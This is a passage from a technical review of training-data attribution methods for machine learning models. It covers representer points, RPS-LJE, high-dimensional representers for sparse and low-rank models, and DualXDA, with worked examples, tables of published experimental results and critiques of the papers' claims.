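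The two methods also agreed on most film reviews, but on German Credit, a dataset of loan applicants, the median correlation between their scores for the top applicants was about −0.06. Sui and colleagues attribute such disagreements to the added and the multiplied factor, but with two classes these could only flip the sign of a correlation, not bring it close to zero. The formal factoring is one possible cause, because it makes the first part of the score differ between training examples.

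### How the Hessian separates test images

The inverse Hessian can produce individual lists because it shrinks the directions that all the images of a class share and stretches those in which they differ. Consider a class whose training images all have feature vectors (1, 0.1) or (1, −0.1), in equal numbers. Under the squared loss, the curvature is 1 along the first feature and 0.01 along the second. Let P be a training image with features (1, 0.1) and a residual of 1, and Q one with features (1, −0.1) and a residual of 2. Two test images then get these scores, leaving out constant factors:

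| Test features | P, plain inner product | Q, plain inner product | P, with H⁻¹ | Q, with H⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.1) | 1.01 | 1.98 | 2 | 0 |
| (1, −0.1) | 0.99 | 2.02 | 0 | 4 |

Q ranks first for both test images under the plain inner product because Q has a larger residual. When the score includes the inverse Hessian, the matching training image ranks first for each test image.

Damping can undo this. In the example, Q again ranks first for both test images once δ exceeds about 0.02. The threshold is lower for a confident classifier, because the curvature of the cross-entropy with a single logit is proportional to p(1 − p). If the network gives every training image a probability of 0.99, the threshold falls to about 0.0002, less than the 0.0005 that a typical weight decay would add.

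If the features of a class had collapsed completely, correcting the scores with the Hessian could not recover the lost differences. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023) examines whether finer structure survives within the classes. If it does, a method that stretches the directions of low variation might find it, but would also amplify any noise in those directions.

### Large residuals can still dominate

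Sui and colleagues say that the inverse Hessian reduces the risk of giving too much weight to training examples with large errors. Hammoudeh and Lowd write that the new weights depend less on an example's loss. But the residual rᵢ still multiplies the ranking term, just as it multiplies the representer value. The Hessian changes the similarity, so it helps only if the new similarity varies enough to outweigh the differences between residuals.

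Research on influence functions suggests that the inverse Hessian often doesn't prevent the same few training examples from being selected repeatedly, as happened when Hanawa and colleagues tested the influence function. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe two methods for dealing with this problem. RelatIF, by Barshan and colleagues, divides each influence value by the length of H⁻¹gᵢ, which is roughly the distance that the training example moves the weights. Hammoudeh and Lowd's own method, renormalised influence, rescales every gradient to length one.

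In the example with P and Q, replacing the gradients with unit vectors gives each test image its own list without a Hessian. The residuals drop out, and each test image gets the training image with the more similar features, though the margin is only 2 per cent. But a residual of 2 then counts no more than one of 0.002, even though large gradients strongly affect training, as Hammoudeh and Lowd themselves stress.

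### Correcting flipped labels

Sui and colleagues compared the methods on three tasks after flipping some of the training labels. For film reviews, they used a Bi-LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions. For German Credit, they used XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees. The shares of flipped labels below are the settings in their published code.

| Task | Model | Labels flipped | Test accuracy before flipping | Test accuracy after flipping | Repeats |
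|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, horses and cars | ResNet-20 | 20% | 100% | 89% | 10 |
| IMDB film reviews | Bi-LSTM | 20% | 89.8% | 70.9% | 5 |
| German Credit | XGBoost | 30% | 78.5% | 73.4% | 10 |

As in the test by Yeh and colleagues, a simulated user corrected labels, starting with the most suspicious. Sui and colleagues retrained the model after every 5 per cent of the data. They ranked training examples by the absolute value of each example's contribution to its own logit. For influence functions, they used each example's estimated effect on its own loss.

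After checking 40 per cent of the images, the user had found about 60 more wrong labels with RPS-LJE than with RPS-L2, or 3 per cent of the roughly 2,000 flipped labels. On the film reviews, the gain was about 35 labels, or 1 per cent. The credit comparison left out RPS-L2 because refitting with an L2 penalty doesn't work for an ensemble of trees. RPS-LJE did slightly better than influence functions on all three tasks, and all the methods clearly beat random checking.

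These gains are small, and they don't show that RPS-LJE has fixed the class-level lists, because using each training example as its own test input produces no list for a particular prediction. *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (2024) similarly points out that, in this setting, influence functions and TracIn measure only the size of each example's gradient. It adds that mislabelled examples can have smaller gradients than clean ones, in which case the search for them fails. This could happen when a network has memorised the wrong labels.

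RPS-LJE may have an advantage with memorised labels. Its ranking term for an example's effect on itself is the residual times f(xᵢ)ᵀH⁻¹f(xᵢ). The second factor is closely related to leverage, which is high for memorised examples, so they can rank higher than they would by residual alone. This might explain the 60 additional labels, though Sui and colleagues did not test it.

The other part of the score could work against this. The share vᵀf(xᵢ)/n is no longer the same for every training example, because the test input now changes with the training example. Suppose an image of a horse is labelled "car", but the network still recognises the horse. The logit for "car" is then negative and the residual positive, so the two parts partly cancel. Ranking by the second part alone would avoid the cancellation.

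### Lists that fit the test input

Sui and colleagues also looked at individual predictions, where RPS-LJE gave each of the four cars a different list. In another check, they replaced a key word in a training review with a synonym, such as "good" with "great", and used the edited review as a test input. In all three examples they show, RPS-LJE and the influence function ranked the original review first. RPS-L2 ranked an unrelated review first each time, and it was the same review in two of the three cases.

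This looks better than the result of Pezeshkpour and colleagues, whose influence functions rarely ranked a sentence first for its own prediction. One reason may be that Sui and colleagues excluded all misclassified training examples from the film review and credit lists because such examples have large gradients. RPS-L2 had the same advantage and still returned identical lists, so the Hessian seems to contribute something. But the experiment doesn't show how RPS-LJE would rank the reviews with the misclassified ones included, and a user searching for mislabelled data would want those in the list.

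For a favourable review beginning with "This", the three training reviews that RPS-LJE ranked highest also began with "This". Sui and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned to associate the word with favourable reviews. That would be useful to know, but the match could also be a coincidence, since many reviews begin that way. An easy test would be to change the first word and see whether the prediction changes. Sui and colleagues also judged the lists for the credit data by how closely the listed applicants resembled the test applicant. A close resemblance shows that the lists are plausible, but not that they are correct.

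### Step size, early stopping and later use

RPS-LJE has no λ, but its rankings could depend on the size of the ascent step. For one test image, Sui and colleagues tried four learning rates between 0.0005 and 0.01 and got the same top three training images in the same order each time. In a further check, the top three stayed the same up to a learning rate of 10, and only the third changed at 100.

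This stability is expected because the gradient is close to zero at the trained weights. Even a high learning rate may barely move them, so the residuals and the Hessian stay nearly the same. Varying the damping constant δ would have been a harder test, because δ is a closer counterpart to λ, and both add a multiple of the identity to the Hessian.

Sui and colleagues name early stopping as an exception to their assumption that the gradient is close to zero. If the average gradient at the trained weights is some vector g, the sum misses the logit by

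gᵀH⁻¹f(x)

In a direction where the curvature is 0.001, the inverse Hessian multiplies the leftover gradient by 1,000, much as a small λ does in RPS-L2. RPS-LJE needs no refit, but its derivation still sets the gradient to zero. It therefore presumes a stationary point, although Hammoudeh and Lowd write that it doesn't. The leftover gradient doesn't change the ranking terms themselves, but it makes them less reliable as estimates of removal effects, since the influence function also assumes a minimum.

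Independent tests of RPS-LJE are hard to find. DEEL's software library offers it as an improvement on RPS-L2, but *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) still uses the original version when it discusses representer points. Sui and colleagues did not run a case deletion test, which would show whether deleting the examples listed for one prediction changes it more than deleting the list shared by its class. The test should also include an ordinary last-layer influence function on the logit for comparison, because RPS-LJE ranks examples in almost the same way, so the ascent step may add nothing.

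## Representers for sparse and low-rank models

The original representer theorem needs an L2 penalty, but many models use another one. An ℓ1 penalty, λ Σⱼ|θⱼ|, sets most of the weights θⱼ to exactly zero, which suits a text classifier with a million word features. A nuclear-norm penalty suits a recommender system that fills in a huge table of ratings from a few patterns of taste. Tsai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Regularized High-dimensional Models*, derived decompositions for both. They call the terms high-dimensional representers, because such penalties are common when a model may have more parameters than training examples. (Tsai and Ravikumar also wrote the paper on generalized representers, with Yeh.)

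### Why the L2 argument fails

Take a linear model that gives an input x the score xᵀθ. The input may also be the feature vector of a network whose other layers stay fixed. Training minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, xᵢᵀθ) + λ r(θ)

where r is the penalty. Setting the gradient to zero and dividing by λ gives

∇r(θ) = Σᵢ αᵢ xᵢ, where αᵢ = −ℓ′(yᵢ, xᵢᵀθ)/(λn)

and ℓ′ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the score. For the squared L2 norm, the left side is 2θ. Halving both sides writes θ as a weighted sum of the training inputs, which is the step on which Yeh and colleagues built their theorem. For the ℓ1 norm, the left side contains only the signs of the weights. A weight of 0.01 and a weight of 100 both contribute +1, so the training inputs add up to a vector of signs from which nobody can read off θ.

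The absolute value also has a kink at zero, where it has no derivative. The usual substitute is a subgradient, the slope of a line that touches the graph at that point and never rises above the graph. At zero, every slope from −1 to 1 is a subgradient. At a minimum of the regularized loss, some subgradient g of the penalty must satisfy g = Σᵢ αᵢ xᵢ.

The geometric proof of the classical theorem also fails, because removing the part of θ orthogonal to all training inputs shortens θ but can increase its ℓ1 norm. Suppose the only training example is (2, 1) with target 1, the loss is ½(y − xᵀθ)², and λ = 0.5. The solution is θ = (0.375, 0), since the first feature produces twice as much output per unit of weight. Removing the orthogonal part leaves (0.3, 0.15). The output on the training example is still 0.75, but the ℓ1 norm rises from 0.375 to 0.45.

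*When is there a representer theorem?* (Argyriou, Micchelli and Pontil, 2008) proves that a penalty guarantees a solution that is a weighted sum of the training inputs, whatever the data, only if the penalty is a nondecreasing function of the Euclidean length ‖θ‖. *The representer theorem for Hilbert spaces* (2012) proves that this condition is necessary for all lower semicontinuous penalties, including the ℓ1 norm. Because the ℓ1 norm is not a function of ‖θ‖, a decomposition for the ℓ1 penalty has to transform the training inputs before adding them up.

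### From the subgradient back to the weights

Tsai and colleagues look for a linear operator P that turns the subgradient back into the weights, so that Pg = θ. Applying it to both sides of g = Σᵢ αᵢ xᵢ gives

θ = Σᵢ αᵢ P xᵢ, and so x′ᵀθ = Σᵢ αᵢ x′ᵀP xᵢ

for any test input x′. The global importance αᵢ is again proportional to the residual for common losses, and the local importance is now x′ᵀP xᵢ. If P is symmetric and positive semi-definite, this similarity is a kernel. For the squared L2 norm, P is half the identity matrix, and the result is the original theorem.

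To find P for other penalties, they use an idea from *A Unified Framework for High-Dimensional Analysis of M-Estimators with Decomposable Regularizers* (2010). A penalty is decomposable with respect to two orthogonal subspaces A and B if

r(u + v) = r(u) + r(v) for every u in A and v in B

For the ℓ1 norm, A contains the vectors that are zero outside a chosen set of features, and B contains the vectors that are zero on that set. When a vector from A is added to a vector from B, the norm of the result is the sum of their norms, because no feature is nonzero in both.

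If θ lies in A, decomposability means that adding a small v from B raises the penalty by the full λr(v), so the loss must fall by at least that much to justify the change. Under the squared L2 norm, the same v adds only λ‖v‖², which is negligible when v is small, so a feature gets some weight even if it improves the loss only slightly. This is why ℓ1 models have weights of exactly zero and L2 models rarely do.

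At a solution θ in A, every subgradient consists of a part in A, which θ determines, and a part in B, which can vary. The operator P must rescale the first part to recover θ and delete the second part, so two inputs count as similar only if they agree in the subspace the model uses. Tsai and colleagues describe P as positive definite, but an operator that deletes anything can only be positive semi-definite, which is sufficient for a kernel.

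### The sparse case

For the ℓ1 norm, P multiplies each feature by the absolute value of its weight. If θⱼ isn't zero, the subgradient's entry is sign(θⱼ), and |θⱼ| · sign(θⱼ) = θⱼ. If θⱼ is zero, the entry can be anything between −1 and 1, but multiplying it by zero gives zero, which is again θⱼ. The score therefore decomposes as

x′ᵀθ = Σᵢ αᵢ Σⱼ |θⱼ| xᵢⱼ x′ⱼ

where xᵢⱼ is feature j of training example i.

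Two training examples show the difference from the plain inner product. Their inputs are (1, 1) and (1, −1), both have target 1, the loss is ½(y − xᵀθ)², and λ = 0.5. The first feature predicts the target and the second doesn't, so the solution is θ = (0.5, 0). The model outputs 0.5 on both examples, so both residuals are 0.5. Since λn = 1, both weights α are also 0.5. For the test input (2, 3), the model predicts 1.

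| Training input | α | Plain inner product | α times inner product | Similarity weighted by \|θ\| | Representer value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (1, −1) | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sum | | | 2.0 | | 1.0 |

The plain inner products make the first example look strongly excitatory and the second inhibitory, entirely because of a feature the model ignores. They also sum to 2 instead of 1. The weighted similarity attributes half of the prediction to each example.

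A feature with zero weight can still affect what happens when an example is removed. In this model, deleting either example while holding λn at 1 sets both weights to zero and drops the prediction from 1 to 0, so the equal shares are a fair guide to the effect of removal. With half the penalty, the solution is (0.75, 0), the prediction is 1.5, and the shares are again equal at 0.75 each. But deleting the second example at this same λn leaves only (1, 1), where the two features are equal. The weights (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) then fit equally well, but they predict 1 and 1.5 respectively. If the first example is deleted instead, the equally good solutions give predictions anywhere from 1 down to −1.5. The second feature has zero weight only because both examples were in the training set, and a similarity computed within the fitted subspace can't show that.

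### Other operators

The condition Pg = θ doesn't determine P uniquely. With two or more active features, a different operator, θθᵀ/‖θ‖₁, also satisfies it, because θᵀg = Σⱼ|θⱼ| = ‖θ‖₁, the ℓ1 norm of θ. This operator is symmetric and positive semi-definite, and its output lies in A, as Tsai and colleagues require. Any weighted average of the two operators also meets all these conditions.

Suppose the training inputs are (1, 0) with target 2 and (0, 1) with target −3, and λn = 1 as before. The solution is θ = (1, −2), with α = 1 for the first example and −1 for the second. The test input (1, 1) then has a score of −1, which the three operators divide as follows:

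| Training input | diag\|θ\| | θθᵀ/‖θ‖₁ | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.00 | −0.33 | 0.33 |
| (0, 1) | −2.00 | −0.67 | −1.33 |
| Sum | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The first example is excitatory under two of the operators and inhibitory under the third. We can choose the operator freely, just as we can choose the similarity measure for an L2 model.

Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that P may not be unique and suggest averaging the similarities from the different operators. Averaging isn't possible in general, because there are infinitely many operators and no obvious way to weight them. A better reason to choose diag|θ| is that it treats each feature separately, as the ℓ1 norm does. It is the only diagonal operator that maps every subgradient at θ back to θ. The other two mix features, so a training example can get credit for one feature because the test input has another.

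### Deletion tests on sparse classifiers

Tsai and colleagues ran the case deletion test on logistic regressions with an ℓ1 penalty. The 20 newsgroups data consist of about 18,000 training posts with 1,355,191 features, sorted into two groups of topics. Gisette contains handwritten 4s and 9s, and Rcv1 contains news articles. All three models classified about 97.5 per cent of the test examples correctly. For each of 1,600 test inputs, the researchers deleted the 1 to 5 per cent of training examples with the most positive values, which should lower the score, or those with the most negative values, which should raise it. The average changes in the score were:

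| Dataset | Deleted | High-dimensional representers | L2 representers | Influence functions | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 newsgroups | Positive | −3.73 | −2.47 | −2.58 | 0.01 |
| 20 newsgroups | Negative | 7.48 | 5.21 | 4.89 | 0.00 |
| Gisette | Positive | −1.00 | −0.58 | −0.53 | 0.01 |
| Gisette | Negative | 3.12 | 2.12 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| Rcv1 | Positive | −3.21 | −2.78 | −2.65 | 0.01 |
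| Rcv1 | Negative | 3.17 | 2.73 | 3.07 | 0.01 |

High-dimensional representers moved the score furthest in every row, although their lead over influence functions in the last row is within the margin of error. For the L2 representers, Tsai and colleagues multiplied each example's residual by the plain inner product, without refitting the model with an L2 penalty. The two methods therefore use the same global importance and differ only in similarity, so the comparison shows that weighting the features by |θ| helps predict the effect of deletion.

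Influence functions did worse, which is more surprising because they are meant to estimate the effect of removal. Tsai and colleagues used a version for ℓ1 models that computes the Hessian only over the features with nonzero weights. It assumes that the same features stay active after the deletion, which is reasonable for one example but doubtful for 5 per cent of the data, or 900 newsgroup posts. The inverse Hessian also gives less weight to examples whose removal their neighbours would compensate for, which is a mistake if the neighbours are deleted too. So the results show that high-dimensional representers are good at finding groups of examples that matter jointly, but they may not be better at ranking single examples. That would be easy to test here, since logistic regression has no random initialisation to obscure the effect of one deletion.

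High-dimensional representers were also much faster than influence functions. On 20 newsgroups, they took 61 milliseconds to compute the values of all training examples for one prediction, compared with 2,678 for influence functions and 59 for L2 representers. On the other two datasets, they were about 25 and 42 times as fast as influence functions.

### Low-rank models

The nuclear norm is the matrix counterpart of the ℓ1 norm. The singular value decomposition Θ = UΣVᵀ expresses any matrix Θ as a sum of simple patterns. In a table of film ratings, with a row per user and a column per film, each pattern combines a profile of users with a profile of films. The diagonal matrix Σ contains the strengths of the patterns, called singular values, and the number of patterns is the rank. The nuclear norm ‖Θ‖\* is the sum of the singular values. Penalising it removes weak patterns altogether, just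 as the ℓ1 penalty removes weak features.

The subgradients of the nuclear norm at Θ have the form

G = UVᵀ + W, with UᵀW = 0, WV = 0 and no singular value of W above 1

The first part contains the patterns of Θ with every strength replaced by 1, so it plays the role of the signs in the ℓ1 case. Multiplying from the left by UΣUᵀ restores the strengths and deletes W:

UΣUᵀ(UVᵀ + W) = UΣVᵀ = Θ

Multiplying from the right by VΣVᵀ does the same. (The paper writes this factor as VᵀΣV in one formula, but those dimensions don't match.) The two operators lead to different explanations, which Tsai and colleagues call column-based and row-based because they compare inputs in the column space and the row space of Θ, respectively.

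The row-based version is consistent with an older result. Argyriou and colleagues discuss problems in which each column of a matrix holds the weights for a separate task. With the nuclear norm, each column is a weighted sum of the training inputs from all the tasks. The row-based formula gives the coefficients in this sum, where an input from another task is weighted in proportion to its residual and to the similarity of the two tasks under VΣVᵀ.

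### Splitting a predicted rating

In matrix factorisation, each training example is one known rating, which corresponds to an input matrix with a single 1 in the cell for that user and film. Let uᵢ be row i of U√Σ and vⱼ row j of V√Σ. The predicted rating of user i for film j is then uᵢᵀvⱼ. The column-based attribution of the prediction for user s and film t is

Θₛₜ = Σᵢ αᵢₜ uᵢᵀuₛ, summed over the users i who rated film t

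and the row-based attribution is

Θₛₜ = Σⱼ αₛⱼ vⱼᵀvₜ, summed over the films j that user s rated

So the same prediction can be divided among other people's ratings of the film or among the user's own ratings of other films. In *Explaining Latent Factor Models for Recommendation with Influence Functions*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2018) had already used influence functions to produce both of these familiar forms of explanation, which they called "neighbor-style explanations".

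A table with two users and two films can be solved by hand. Ann gave film B 4 stars. Ben gave film A 4 stars and film B 3 stars. With the loss ½(y − Θₛₜ)² and λn = 1, the fitted table contains a 3 in every cell, including the empty one, Ann's rating of film A. There are at least three ways to divide this prediction:

| Training rating | Residual | Among users of film A | Among Ann's films | Among all ratings |
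|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, film B: 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Ben, film A: 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Ben, film B: 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The first attribution gives all the credit to Ben's rating of film A, and the second gives it all to Ann's rating of film B. The third comes from an operator that isn't in the paper, which multiplies by UΣUᵀ on the left and VVᵀ on the right. This operator maps the subgradient back to Θ, as the two published operators do, and its output lies in the subspace A, as required. The published operators don't meet that requirement because each restricts only one side of the matrix. Under the third attribution, a rating can contribute even if it involves a different user and a different film.

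Tsai and colleagues conclude from their formulas that only ratings by the same user or of the same film are relevant to a prediction, but this follows from their choice of operators rather than from the model. Ben's rating of film B has a residual of zero, so it gets no share under any of the three. Yet that rating alone fixes the prediction for Ann and film A at 3. If it is deleted and λn stays at 1, the training objective is the same for every prediction from −3 to 3.

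To produce a single ranking, Tsai and colleagues combine the values from both attributions into one list. The list adds up to twice the prediction, so the values have to be halved to be read as shares of it. The two kinds of value also aren't quite comparable. If 1,000 people rated the film and the user rated 50 films, both sets of values add up to the same prediction, but the average value for the user's own ratings is 20 times as large. The user's ratings could therefore push everyone else's down the ranking.

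### Recommenders trained without the penalty

Few recommenders use the nuclear norm directly. Most learn a short vector for each user and each item, usually with stochastic gradient descent, and predict a rating from the inner product of the two. Limiting the number of entries in each vector limits the rank of the table, but Tsai and colleagues write the objective without a penalty. They assume such a model is implicitly regularised and apply the same formula, leaving out the unknown factor 1/(λn).

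If training reaches a stationary point without a penalty, the terms of the row-based attribution add up to zero whatever rating the model predicts, so no choice of λ can turn them into shares of the prediction. At such a point, the gradient with respect to each user's vector is zero. For user s, this means that the vectors of the films that user rated, weighted by the residuals, add up to zero. Taking the inner product of this sum with the vector of film t gives the sum of the attribution's terms, which is therefore also zero.

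Ordinary weight decay would restore the exact sum. Suppose the objective includes the penalty λ times the sum of the squared lengths of all user and item vectors. Setting the gradient for user s to zero then gives

uₛ = Σⱼ αₛⱼ vⱼ, and so uₛᵀvₜ = Σⱼ αₛⱼ vⱼᵀvₜ

with αₛⱼ = −ℓ′/(2λn). This is the L2 theorem again, with the film vectors as the features. Tsai and colleagues write that L2 representers don't apply here because the last step is a product of two matrices. But once the film vectors are held fixed, the score is linear in the user's vector, and holding the features fixed is what Yeh and colleagues do in any network.

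The lengths of the vectors also affect the similarities. Doubling every user vector and halving every film vector leaves all predictions unchanged, but it makes users look four times as similar and films a quarter as similar. Tsai and colleagues avoid this by computing the singular value decomposition of the fitted table and dividing each singular value equally between the user and film vectors. They don't have to build the whole table, which would have 575 million cells for their Amazon data, because they can compute the decomposition from the two much smaller matrices of vectors.

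They apply the same formula to two-tower models, in which one neural network computes the user's vector and another the item's. They treat both networks as fixed encoders, as the original method treats the lower layers. Again, the terms don't add up to the score. One could get an exact explanation by keeping the item vectors fixed and refitting the user's vector with an L2 penalty, provided the refitted vector gives nearly the same predictions.

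One of their examples concerns a user with 87 film ratings, for whom a matrix factorisation predicted 3.89 stars for *Star Trek VI*. The six past ratings with the largest values were:

| Film | User's rating | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Men in Black | 3 | −4.55 |
| Diabolique | 2 | −4.03 |
| Independence Day | 5 | 3.52 |
| Star Trek IV | 5 | 3.12 |
| Star Trek V | 2 | −2.86 |
| Star Trek: First Contact | 5 | 2.59 |

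The model never saw titles or genres, so it seems to have learned from the ratings alone that the three *Star Trek* films belong together. Tsai and colleagues note that ratings of 2 and 3 lowered the prediction and ratings of 5 raised it, but this isn't a general rule. In their example for *Star Wars*, a 5 for the drama *Soul Food* had a value of −8.67. Unless the model had predicted more than 5 stars for *Soul Food*, the residual for that rating was positive, so the two films' vectors must point in roughly opposite directions. In that case, the model treats liking one film as a sign of disliking the other.

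### Deletion tests on recommenders

Tsai and colleagues tested three kinds of recommender: matrix factorisation with the nuclear norm, matrix factorisation without it, and YoutubeNet, a two-tower model. MovieLens-1M contains about a million film ratings, and the Amazon data contain 284,867 ratings of video games. For each prediction, the researchers deleted 10 to 50 ratings from MovieLens or 3 to 15 from Amazon and retrained the model.

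They compared high-dimensional representers with FIA, the fast influence method of Cheng and colleagues. Ordinary influence functions took up to an hour for a single prediction on MovieLens-1M. FIA saves time by using the fact that a prediction depends directly on only two vectors, the user's and the item's. An appendix adds TracInCP, the version of TracIn that compares gradients at a few saved checkpoints. Each cell below shows the average change after deleting the most positive ratings, then the most negative. Ratings run from −1 to 1.

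| Data and model | High-dimensional representers | FIA | TracInCP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, nuclear norm | −0.225 / 0.160 | – | – | −0.002 / −0.002 |
| MovieLens, no penalty | −0.196 / 0.169 | −0.101 / 0.072 | −0.217 / 0.161 | −0.002 / −0.001 |
| MovieLens, YoutubeNet | −0.227 / 0.214 | −0.096 / 0.113 | −0.161 / 0.165 | −0.001 / 0.006 |
| Amazon, no penalty | −0.184 / 0.080 | −0.123 / −0.009 | −0.312 / 0.158 | −0.070 / −0.077 |
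| Amazon, YoutubeNet | −0.234 / 0.294 | −0.056 / 0.069 | −0.245 / 0.276 | −0.032 / −0.032 |

High-dimensional representers beat FIA throughout, usually by a wide margin. A change of 0.2 corresponds to 0.4 stars, which is substantial given that at most 50 of a million ratings were deleted. On the Amazon data, where the average user has only about 18 ratings and the average product fewer than 8, random deletion also lowered the predictions, probably because it removed much of the model's information about the user and the product.

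On the Amazon data, TracInCP did much better than Tsai and colleagues' method when the model was a plain matrix factorisation, and about equally well when it was YoutubeNet. On MovieLens, it was clearly worse for YoutubeNet. Tsai and colleagues explain its success on plain matrix factorisation by the fact that TracInCP has the same formula as their method at any one checkpoint, so it amounts to an average over several stages of training. The shared formula also explains why their method works even on models without a penalty. For those models, the values are inner products of gradients rather than shares of a prediction, and they indicate how a training step on one rating would change the prediction for another.

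The model the theorem applies to had the weakest test, because it was compared only with random deletion. It was also the least accurate on MovieLens, with an average error of 0.54 (about 1.1 stars), compared with 0.36 (about 0.7 stars) for the other two. Its training stopped after at most 20 iterations, so it may not have reached the minimum that the exact sum requires.

Another experiment used the values to improve the training data. Many recommenders learn from clicks or purchases, which show what people like but not what they dislike. A common solution is to treat every other user-item pair as a negative example, although users would have liked some of these items. Tsai and colleagues tried to find these false negatives in a smaller MovieLens dataset. For each negative pair, they added up its values for all the known positive pairs. They then removed the pairs with the lowest totals,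 since these most lowered the model's scores for the known positives. This method found slightly fewer false negatives than FIA or ranking by training loss. But after retraining, the model recommended more of the films that users had liked in the test data.

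## Surrogate models fitted on the network's features

When Yeh and colleagues refit the last layer of a trained network, they explain a slightly different model from the original. Several later methods also explain a substitute model, called a surrogate. They fit a simple convex model to the original model's internal representations of the training examples, solve it to its optimum, and read each example's contribution from the solution. These methods are more flexible, because the surrogate can use a different loss from the original, and the original doesn't have to be a neural network.

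### A support vector machine as the last layer

DualView, which Yolcu and colleagues later extended and renamed DualXDA, fits a support vector machine to the training images' feature vectors and labels. The machine minimises

½‖W‖² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ

where each slack ξᵢ is at least zero and, for every class j other than the label y of example i,

Φ_y(xᵢ) − Φⱼ(xᵢ) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ

The logit of the correct class is supposed to beat every other logit by a margin of at least 1. The slack is the amount by which an example falls short, and C > 0 is the price of a shortfall. This is the primal problem. At its solution, each slack equals the hinge loss,

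L = max(0, 1 + maxⱼ Φⱼ − Φ_y), with j running over the other classes

so the problem is ordinary training with an L2 penalty and C = 1/(2λn). The theorem of Yeh and colleagues then gives the weights as αᵢⱼ = −C ∂L/∂Φⱼ(xᵢ).

If an example clears the margin, its loss is zero and stays zero under small changes, so all its weights are exactly zero, whereas under the softmax every example has some nonzero weight. If it falls short of the margin, its weight is C for its own class, −C for the highest-scoring other class, and zero for the rest. If it is exactly on the margin, the loss is not differentiable, and the weight for the labelled class can be anything from 0 to C. The examples with nonzero weights are the support vectors.

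The dual problem finds the weights directly, including those of the examples on the margin. It maximises

Σᵢ αᵢ,y − ½ Σᵢ Σₖ f(xᵢ)ᵀf(xₖ) Σⱼ αᵢⱼ αₖⱼ

where αᵢ,y is an example's weight for its own label. That weight can't exceed C, the weights for other classes can't be positive, and each example's weights sum to zero. The second term is ½‖W‖², written with W as a weighted sum of the training features.

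A model with one feature f and one weight w shows the sparsity. It predicts the first class if its score wf is positive and the second if it is negative. With C = 1 and the three training examples below, the hinge loss gives w = 1 and the logistic loss, the two-class form of the cross-entropy, gives w = 0.78. For a test input with feature 1, the scores divide as follows:

| Training feature | Class | Value, logistic loss | Value, hinge loss | Removal effect, hinge loss |
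|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | first | 0.264 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | first | 0.314 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | second | 0.202 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sum | | 0.780 | 1 | |

The first example is far beyond the margin, so it has zero weight under the hinge loss, but it accounts for a third of the score under the logistic loss. The zero is reliable in one respect, because deleting an example with no weight and refitting the support vector machine never changes the solution.

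Nonzero weights are less reliable. Yolcu and colleagues state a theorem that an example's value equals the rate at which the score changes as the example's loss gets less weight, unless the example lies exactly on the margin. Shares and influence would then be the same thing. But the theorem fails for the third example in the table, which is not on the margin and has a value of 0.5. Reducing its weight, or even deleting it, leaves w at 1. The proof sets the Hessian to the identity, which is the curvature of the penalty alone. This leaves out the kink in the second example's loss, which holds w in place because that example lies on the margin. As the third example loses weight, the second gains enough to keep w at 1.

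This is not rare. If the features separate the classes and C is large enough, every support vector lies exactly on the margin, so the theorem covers only examples with zero weight.

### Quality, speed and sparsity

Yolcu and colleagues compared DualXDA with eight other methods, including representer points, TracIn, TRAK and three versions of influence functions. They used a small network for handwritten digits, a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for animal photographs. Averaged over seven kinds of test, DualXDA ranked fourth on the digits, second on CIFAR-10 and first on the animals.

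On the animal images, DualXDA's clearest advantage was in finding shortcuts. The test adds an artificial change to some training images of one class, and the network learns to rely on it. When the same change misleads the network on a test image, a method should rank those training images highest. DualXDA got a perfect score, representer points scored 0.2, and the other methods failed almost completely. When Yolcu and colleagues retrained the network on random subsets of the data, DualXDA ranked third at predicting the resulting outputs. It was outside the top three when they deleted the 10 per cent of images each method ranked highest and measured the damage.

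DualXDA ranked in the top three on eight of nine scores for the animal data, but with C chosen separately for each score. Having many support vectors worked best for finding shortcuts, while having few worked best for choosing a small representative training set. Someone looking for an unknown shortcut has no such score to guide the choice of C.

Representer points did poorly at finding mislabelled animal images, although they had worked well for Yeh and colleagues. This may be because the refit matched the network's outputs instead of the labels. DualXDA fits the labels, so a mislabelled image that falls short of the margin gets the full weight C.

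The speed-up of up to 11,000 times over the fastest influence functions counts only the time per explanation. With preparation included, DualXDA was 175 times faster on the digits, 383 times on CIFAR-10 and 520 times on the animals. It needs to store only the feature vectors of the support vectors. Fitting the support vector machine could become a bottleneck on very large datasets because the standard algorithm is hard to run in parallel.

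Yolcu and colleagues found that stopping the fit early works well in practice. Early stopping does less harm here than in the original method because a dual solver builds W from the weights αᵢ, so the terms add up to the surrogate's score even before the weights are optimal.

With C = 0.1, about 0.1 per cent of the animal photographs made up the entire attribution. Yolcu and colleagues also tried computing ordinary representer values and keeping only the largest weights, with as many examples per class as DualXDA had support vectors. On the animals and the digits, these shortened sums matched the network poorly even at the mildest level of truncation, while the match on CIFAR-10 was less affected. The many small terms matter to the total, and the support vector machine can do without them only because it finds its weights under a different loss.

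### From influential images to their features

A list of influential images doesn't show what in them matters, which is the purpose of DualXDA's paired heatmaps.

In one example, a network correctly classified a photograph of a wolf, but the overall heatmap marked the eyes and snout as evidence against "wolf". The strongest inhibitory images all showed foxes, and their heatmaps concentrated on the same facial features. Images of wolves with clearly visible faces made the snout count in favour of "wolf". The network seems to have associated this kind of face more with foxes, which the overall heatmap alone could not show.

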